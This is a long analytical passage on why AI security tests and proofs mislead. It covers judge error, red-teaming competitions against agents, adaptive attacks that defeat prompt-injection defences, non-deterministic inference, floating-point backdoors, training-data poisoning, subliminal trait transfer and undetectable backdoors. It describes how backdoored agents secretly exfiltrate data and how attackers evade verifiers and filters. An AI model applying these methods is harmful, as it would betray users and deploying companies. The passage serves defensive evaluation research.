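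These errors can change a study's conclusion. The rate that a judge reports is

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, so the true attack success rate is 20%. If Gao's error rates applied, the classifier would flag about 117 answers, for a measured rate of 23%. The judge with the lowest recall would flag 6 or 7, for a measured rate of a little over 1%. A reader who saw only the lower measured rate would think the model was quite secure.

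Gao also found that language-model judges are easy to mislead. Surrounding an unchanged harmful answer with innocent-looking text reversed their verdicts 57–100% of the time. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack on judges and 8 defences, and no single defence offered the best balance of robustness, usefulness and cost.

Averaging the scores of several judges may not correct their errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), many judges did little better than random guessing on answers produced by attacks, and averaging their scores did not clearly bring them into line with human ratings. A better precaution is to have people label a sample of the answers and to publish the judge's precision and recall with the results, as Gao recommends.

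An unreliable judge is more dangerous when attacks are automated, because they search for whatever gets a high score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program was supposed to make a model output a certain phrase. The program learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, which raised its score without showing that the defence was weak. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

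Evaluators also need to measure how often a model helps with harmless requests, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect attack success rate. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

### Public competitions against AI agents

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public red-teaming competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, for prizes totalling $171,800. In each of the 44 scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent break a stated policy, for example by revealing another person's medical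 records or making a forbidden purchase.

The participants succeeded more than 62,000 times and got every model to commit every type of violation they were asked to produce. The overall success rate of 12.7% is the share of user sessions that succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded was only about 3.4%, so anyone comparing studies has to check which of these a percentage refers to.

Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time when the attacker's text was planted in outside data, compared with 5.7% when it was typed to the agent. The office assistant is exposed to the more successful kind, since a stranger can put text in its mailbox but can't talk to it directly. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. An automated judge gave the initial verdicts and human experts reviewed appeals, so some of the 62,000 successes may be mistakes, though probably not enough to change these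 findings.

Zou and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. One attempt per scenario caused violations in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition on the same platform, with 13 models and 41 scenarios. Every attack came through outside data, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the harmful action from the user. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate in the earlier competition was similar, at 3.4%, but the models, scenarios and rules were different, so the similarity isn't evidence that security stayed the same.

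| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

The table leaves out four scenarios from a trial round. Only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. The second figure matters more to a company, because an attacker needs only one email to succeed.

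The organisers' description of their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability seems too strong. They reason that participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. This does raise the rates, but many attempts were early drafts or came from beginners, which lowers them. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably succeed more often.

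### Attackers who adapt to a defence

A defence that a company adds in response to these results may stop almost every attack in a published set and still fail against others. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of the 12 with success rates above 90%.

The researchers used a program that repeatedly proposed attacks, ran them on the defended system, scored the outcomes and used the most promising attacks to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts based on the system's responses, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model itself, giving it five tries per session and adjusting its weights according to the scores.

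The table gives some of the results. The first and third defences are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and the rest to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 98% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
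| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 95% |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Attacks that could respond to the defence were tested on the same kind of tasks, and the difference in success rates came from that ability to respond.

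MELON uses a metamorphic relation as a defence. It runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless task. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text and not from the user, so MELON flags it. The search found attacks that took effect only in the normal run. It succeeded 76% of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the design.

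The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of test cases, the fixed attacks succeeded in none, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all. So automated attacks are not yet a substitute for people, although a single attacker is unlikely to have the help of 500 people.

A fixed test set makes a system look more secure than it is, partly because the attack success rate is an average over all the attacks in the set, while an attacker can choose which ones to use. If a filter stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks, the attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker can send just the ten that work.

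Developers also see the published attacks, and may train a model on them or adjust a filter until it catches them. The system then does well on those attacks but may not resist new ones. ETSI warns testers to make sure that a system isn't recognising the test examples and behaving differently for them.

Test results also depend on where the attacks come from. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models in their competition, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have had a perfect score on a test set made from attacks on weak models, even though people had successfully attacked it in 13 scenarios.

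Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that an outsider may lack. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and some attacks could see a filter's score for how likely the text was to be malicious. An outsider who emails the office assistant may get no reply at all, but one with a private copy of the same model and filter can get as much feedback as they want. The study shows that these defences fail against a determined attacker, but not how much effort that takes. The researchers also say that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

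Fixed test sets are still useful because they take little effort to run, allow fair comparisons between versions of the same system, and can reveal failures on old attacks. But a low attack success rate on them is evidence only that the system resists those particular attacks.

### Results for models released in 2026

Developers now publish results for repeated attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures that Anthropic released in July 2026, from a Gray Swan test that gave attackers up to 15 attempts:

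| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, was 5.5%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier, a security writer, concludes that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, but that preventing it in general remains impossible.

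The improvement is probably real, but the exact numbers deserve some caution because Anthropic published them about its own model and its competitors', and because they depend heavily on the attacks used. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

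Anthropic's coding tests are similarly hard to compare. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, but VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8, or 2.09% with safeguards. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable, or the attacks may have improved between the two tests. Finding out would require running the newer attacks on Opus 4.6.

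## Why does non-determinism weaken tests and proofs?

A system is non-deterministic if the same input can produce different outputs. If an evaluator sends the office assistant the same hostile email twice, the assistant may leak the salary file the first time and ignore the email's instruction the second time, even though the model and the code haven't changed. A single test result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Rounding errors cause part of this variation, and they can also invalidate a proof.

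### Where the variation comes from

Some of the randomness is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much the lower-scoring tokens are favoured:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *p*ᵢ is its probability. If only two tokens are plausible, with scores 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At temperature zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token.

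Temperature zero ought to produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, because computers round decimal numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. Many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078125
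- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1

Adding the two small numbers to each other first changes the result, because their sum is just large enough to reach the next value the computer can represent, whereas each is rounded away if added separately. Running a language model involves billions of additions, so such differences can arise in many places.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes the common explanation that the order changes between runs because a graphics processor's parallel units finish in an unpredictable sequence. It argues that this does not happen when a language model answers a request. In its test, a graphics processor repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result each time.

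According to the company, the main cause is batching, because the number of requests in a batch affects how the processor divides each sum. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone in the batch, the processor may split the work between two units and calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch has four requests, each unit has enough to do, so one unit adds all four of a request's numbers in sequence. The assistant's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

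To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. This was one prompt on one model, and the first difference was harmless, but a small numerical difference could also change whether an agent calls a tool.

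Yuan and colleagues examined how much such differences affect test scores by running four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points. (The paper's summary calls this "up to 9% variation", but a standard deviation that large across 12 results means the best and worst were at least 17 points apart.) The length of the model's answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens.

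With only 30 problems, a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups. With much more precise 32-bit numbers (FP32), only 2.2% differed. The researchers tested only small models and did not measure security, so these figures can't be applied directly to attack success rates. But they show that two laboratories could run the same test on the same weights and report noticeably different scores.

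Other variation comes from real changes in the system or its surroundings. When a company rents a model over the internet, the provider may replace it without notice. A system that learns during use or keeps notes from earlier conversations can respond differently on Friday than it did on Monday. An agent's tools return different results as a mailbox fills up or a web page changes.

An evaluator can control most of these causes during a test:

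| Cause | Precaution |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Set the temperature to zero, or fix the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) |
| Rounding and batching | Use a deterministic serving mode, if the cost is acceptable |
| Model updates | Ask the provider for a fixed version and record its name |
| Learning or stored notes | Restore the same saved state before each test |
| Tool results | Record the results once and replay them |

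These precautions make tests easier to compare, but they can make the tested system different from the one people use. If the company runs its assistant at a temperature of 0.7, a test at a temperature of zero may never produce the unlikely response that leaks a file.

### Tests that pass or fail by chance

Developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the office assistant leak a file in 10% of runs. The developers adjust the system prompt, send the email again, and nothing leaks. Even if the adjustment had done nothing, they would have seen this result 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak at the original rate, they would need to send the email 29 times.

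Comparing two versions takes even more runs. If the attack succeeds in 10 of 100 runs before a change and 4 of 100 afterwards, the new version may not be safer, because two equally vulnerable versions would show a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten.

The same problem affects people who report vulnerabilities. Suppose a researcher reports an attack email that works 2% of the time. If the developers try it ten times, there is an 82% chance that every attempt will fail, and they may dismiss the report. Other failures occur only under specific conditions. The cache fault that GRIEF found, for example, appeared only when particular requests overlapped, so replaying the affected question alone would not reproduce it. A useful report should therefore include the model version, the settings, the full prompt with all tool results, and the number of attempts and successes.

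Non-determinism causes false alarms in differential and metamorphic tests, which compare two runs. Suppose the assistant makes an unnecessary document search in 5% of runs, regardless of the email's content. If a tester compares one run on an email with an irrelevant paragraph and one run without it, the probability that only one run includes the search is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. In 1,000 such comparisons, the tester would have about 95 differences to investigate, none of them caused by the paragraph. Repeating both versions and comparing how often the search occurs solves this, but multiplies the computation needed.

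### What a run of failed attacks can show

Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, the probability of seeing no successes is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099, so the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is at most about 1%. For *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

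A limit of 1% sounds reassuring until we consider an attacker who can keep sending emails. At 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The next table shows how many failed attacks an evaluator needs before the upper limit on the attack success rate is acceptably low. The last column assumes the true rate equals that limit.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper limit on success rate | Chance of a success in 100 further attempts |
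|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, but the evaluator can't tell this from the tests. Very few evaluations include 30,000 attempts at one kind of attack.

The attempts in a test are often not independent. An evaluator might reach 300 attempts by writing ten emails and sending each one 30 times. The evaluator then learns a lot about those ten emails but much less about the emails an attacker might write. If most of the variation is between emails, the effective sample is closer to ten, and the upper limit on the share of such emails that work is about 26%.

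Assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success can also exaggerate an attacker's chances. In the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after 100 attempts would be over 99%. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much harder than others, so an attacker who had failed many times was probably facing a hard one.

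In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers planted instructions in the agent's data to carry out one of five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day. The attacks' average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

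The increase from 57% to 80% came only from repeating the same attacks. Based on this result, CAISI advised evaluators to measure success over several attempts when an attacker can easily keep trying. That advice still applies, although the model is now two years old and newer ones resist these attacks much better.

A skilled attacker adapts an email after each failure. The probability of success then changes between attempts, usually rising, so the formula for independent attempts gives the wrong answer. In CAISI's tests, for example, its staff and the UK AI Security Institute used some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office to develop new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

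An evaluator who had seen 300 attacks of the older kind fail would therefore have no statistical basis for a claim about the new kind. The 1% limit applies only to further attempts sampled the same way as those 300, and an attacker can choose attempts differently.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic

A proof avoids these sampling problems because it covers every permitted input. But most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, and the deployed network rounds its results.

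For the small email filter, this makes little difference at ε = 0.1, because the proof showed that the output *y* never falls below 0.1, and rounding errors in a 32-bit calculation of that size are around one ten-millionth. In exact arithmetic, the filter is also safe for an ε just below 0.125, but the lowest possible *y* is then barely above zero, and a rounding error could let a suspicious email through.

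Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found a way to search for such cases. They used MIPVerify, a tool that is meant either to prove that an image classifier is locally robust or to find a counterexample. Their attack works as follows:

1. Take a photograph for which MIPVerify has proved robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
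2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted alteration that brings the network closest to changing its answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to the altered image, around two ten-millionths per colour value, and keep those that push the real network closer to a wrong answer.

If the real network then gives the wrong answer, the image is a counterexample to the proof. The researchers tried this on 64 images with each of five ways of carrying out the network's calculations, all available in PyTorch, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest but least precise method accounted for 32 of the 82, and the other four for between 8 and 18 each. Whether the guarantee held therefore depended on a choice of software that was not specified in the proof.

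The darkened images were selected because they were close to the limit, so the failure rate for ordinary images should be much lower, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images. A developer could leave a margin by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard argue that nobody has shown this margin to be large enough, and that an attacker who supplies the network can design it to magnify rounding errors.

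Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, took up the case in which the attacker supplies the network. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which means that a verifier's guarantee holds for the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which means that it holds for the network as it actually runs. To show the difference, they built backdoors that respond to the computer instead of the input. The simplest one calculates

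2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ should equal 1, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the result is 0. An attacker can connect this result to the rest of the network so that the network behaves well with one value and badly with the other. When this was done to a classifier of handwritten digits, its accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

Other versions detected the order of addition. One, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. An evaluator who tested it only in batches would have judged it highly accurate.

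Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers on the backdoored networks. They ran one of these, β-CROWN, in three configurations. β-CROWN is a method behind the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Every verifier missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based backdoor, although the order-based one never activated in any of the eight environments they tried. The precision backdoor is more worrying in practice because it needs only a difference in number format between the verifier and the deployed system.

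An attacker needs control of the weights to plant these backdoors, so they mainly threaten companies that download a model from a stranger and rely on a proof to decide whether it is safe. Szász and colleagues think a practically sound verifier is feasible if the deployed network always adds numbers in a known order and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules, but they don't offer one. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting networks to a small set of values so that rounding can't affect the result, although researchers know less about training such networks.

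The proof about the office assistant's permission check doesn't have this weakness, because the check compares text and looks up a message number, which involves no decimal arithmetic.

### Making the output repeatable

Software can remove most of the numerical variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a serving system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and random-number state always get exactly the same scores and tokens, however the server schedules them. This definition assumes the same model, software and hardware.

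The usual way to make a model's output deterministic is to add the numbers in every calculation in a fixed order, whatever the size of the batch. This slows the model down because the fastest order varies between batches. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds in the faster of two deterministic versions, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the serving engine SGLang. SGLang also lets each request have its own seed, so replies can be repeatable even above temperature zero.

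Other measurements are less favourable. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a deterministic answer forced a whole batch of 11 into the slower mode and cut the server's output by 56%. Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured reductions of up to 74% on larger models. Their system, CoRun, is faster because it keeps the batch the same size instead of changing the calculations. It reads each new prompt separately, then adds dummy requests to fill the batch while the model writes its replies. Its developers report 15–324% more output than with the fixed-order method, but in the example they give, CoRun was still slower than normal operation. One step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with fixed-order calculations.

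An evaluator also has to check that a "deterministic" mode works for the model being evaluated. The Vosti paper tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang by comparing the models' scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison, but with Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test. In one vLLM configuration, splitting a long prompt into pieces changed the scores in all 90 comparisons. The paper notes that such mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, since the developers may have promised less than full determinism.

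Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and its developers proved that scheduling and caching can't change the scores. The proof is almost 65,000 lines long, for about 14,000 lines of engine code, and it assumes the compiler and the graphics processor work correctly. It also doesn't show that the answers are right, since, as the researchers note, an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

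Repeatable output fixes several of the problems with tests. Developers can replay a reported attack and see the same leak if they have the same set-up and saved tool results. If an old attack stops working after a change to the system prompt, the change must be responsible. Differences between paired runs are no longer random, and a verifier can model a definite order of addition. For a company investigating an incident, this could easily be worth a slower server. Slowing down every ordinary request is harder to justify, but if only the test server is deterministic, its results don't fully describe the server that customers use.

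Determinism doesn't improve the statistics in the same way. On a deterministic server at temperature zero, sending one email 300 times gives no more information than sending it once, so the evaluator needs 300 different emails. Determinism can also help an attacker, because an email that works on an identical private copy will work on the first try against the company, as long as the rest of the prompt is the same.

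Determinism also doesn't make a model less sensitive to small changes of wording. It guarantees the same output for the same input, and an email with one extra comma is a different input. How a model responds to nearby inputs is a separate property, called local robustness. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model's top two candidates for the next word were "have", at 46.65%, and "know", at 46.64%. A deterministic server would choose "have" every time for that exact prompt, but changing "please" to "kindly" earlier in the text could easily reverse the order. If the choice were between refusing a request and carrying it out, an attacker would only need to find wording that tips the choice, and that wording would then work every time on a deterministic server.

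## Why do data of uncertain origin weaken tests and proofs?

A model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, which Google calls just as important as the source code that defines the model. But nobody can review these data line by line. A model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, may learn from 260 billion tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 1,500 years to finish, and would still not know which documents would cause which behaviour.

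The office assistant also depends on data that arrive during use, such as mail, retrieved documents and tool results. These affect only the request at hand unless the assistant stores them, whereas training data can affect every answer because they shaped the weights before the company downloaded the model. An evaluator can rarely examine either kind in full, because most publishers don't release their training data and the assistant will receive new mail after the evaluation.

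### Planting documents in training data

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. An insider can mislabel examples, while an outsider can plant material on the public web and wait for someone to collect it.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed two ways for an outsider to get material into a training set. One exploits the fact that many publishers of image collections distributed only a list of web addresses with captions, and users downloaded the images later. Some of the domains had since expired, so an attacker could buy them and supply different images. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

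The other attack concerned Wikipedia. Developers usually train on a periodic copy of the site, and the program that makes the copy visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach an article and alter the text just beforehand. Volunteers undo most vandalism on the live site within minutes, but the copy keeps the alteration.

A publisher can guard against swapped images by listing each image's hash, a short number computed from the image's contents. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted such checks. However, the checks also reject images that a website has only resized, and they don't help if the attacker altered the image before the publisher first saw it. The study showed that an attacker could place data in a training set, but it did not measure how those data would affect a language model.

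In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400–900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

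The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack. The result also makes filtering a weaker defence, because a filter that removes 99% of 25,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

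The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

These results don't mean that 250 documents would compromise a current commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model and is of little use to an attacker. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers did not check whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

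*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor better suited to stealing data. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy gave a date in 2026 and added a tool call that sent data out. A 2026 date then triggers the extra call, while the user sees the usual reply. Success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. An evaluator who tested such an agent in December 2025, with the correct date, would have found nothing wrong, and one who tested it in 2026 would have had to check the tool calls as well as the replies.

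### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Filters remove data that look harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
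2. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, but only for a few animals in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), their filter removed 23–38% of the number data, and code and written reasoning could also carry traits.

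Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, and that shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

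*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions to most of this. Traits passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, and also when the researchers trained all the weights. In some models, random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number still produced 40–92% of the effect, so shuffling would not have removed it. But traits passed much more weakly between different models. Among students that showed the preference more strongly than every comparison model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters.

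A fondness for cats is harmless to a company, but in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the effect into an attack that can plant password-triggered behaviour. They report that the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a trait different from the teacher's, so a test for the expected trait may miss the change. Developers often train models on the output of other models, so the publisher of the office assistant's model could have passed on a trait without knowing it.

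### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

An evaluator who can't vet the training data might hope to find any backdoor by examining the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this can be infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves loans (+1) or refuses them (−1). The dishonest firm delivers a classifier *g* and keeps a secret key. For any application *x*, the key lets the firm calculate a nearly identical application *x*′ that gets the opposite answer:

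*g*(*x*′) = −*g*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *g* from an honestly trained classifier.

One version works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a component that treats a few insignificant digits of the application as a possible signature on the rest, and reverses the model's answer if the signature is valid. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature. But this guarantee covers only testers who send inputs and look at outputs. Someone with access to the weights might find the added component.

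A stronger version hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The firm runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, but not the transformers used as language models.

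The theorem also limits formal verification. Suppose a training method always produced locally robust classifiers, and an efficient and sound verifier could confirm this for each one. If the method allowed undetectable backdoors, a dishonest firm could produce a classifier that looked just like the robust ones but had an adversarial example for every input. The verifier would have to reject that classifier and accept the others, which would reveal the backdoor. So no such verifier can exist for that method. The theorem does not affect the proof about the small email filter, because that network is small enough to check case by case.

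An attacker who can only plant documents has less power than one who controls training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model learns to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four models with 7–9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and won't have them without a reason to suspect the model. The argument is about reconstructing a trigger rule, and Kaneko does not claim that it makes backdoors easy to detect.

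### What backdoor detectors can find

Practical detectors look for cruder backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It first gives the model the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. A backdoored model tends to respond with fragments of its training data, including the poisoned examples. The scanner then tries phrases from these fragments and looks for signs of a trigger, such as the model attending to the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, or its output becoming much more predictable. An approximate phrase is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger.

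Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, with no false positives among 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit after a run of failed attacks. The scanner has more difficulty when the response varies. It recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

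*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1–70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that used gradients to search for a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks, but never the planted trigger.

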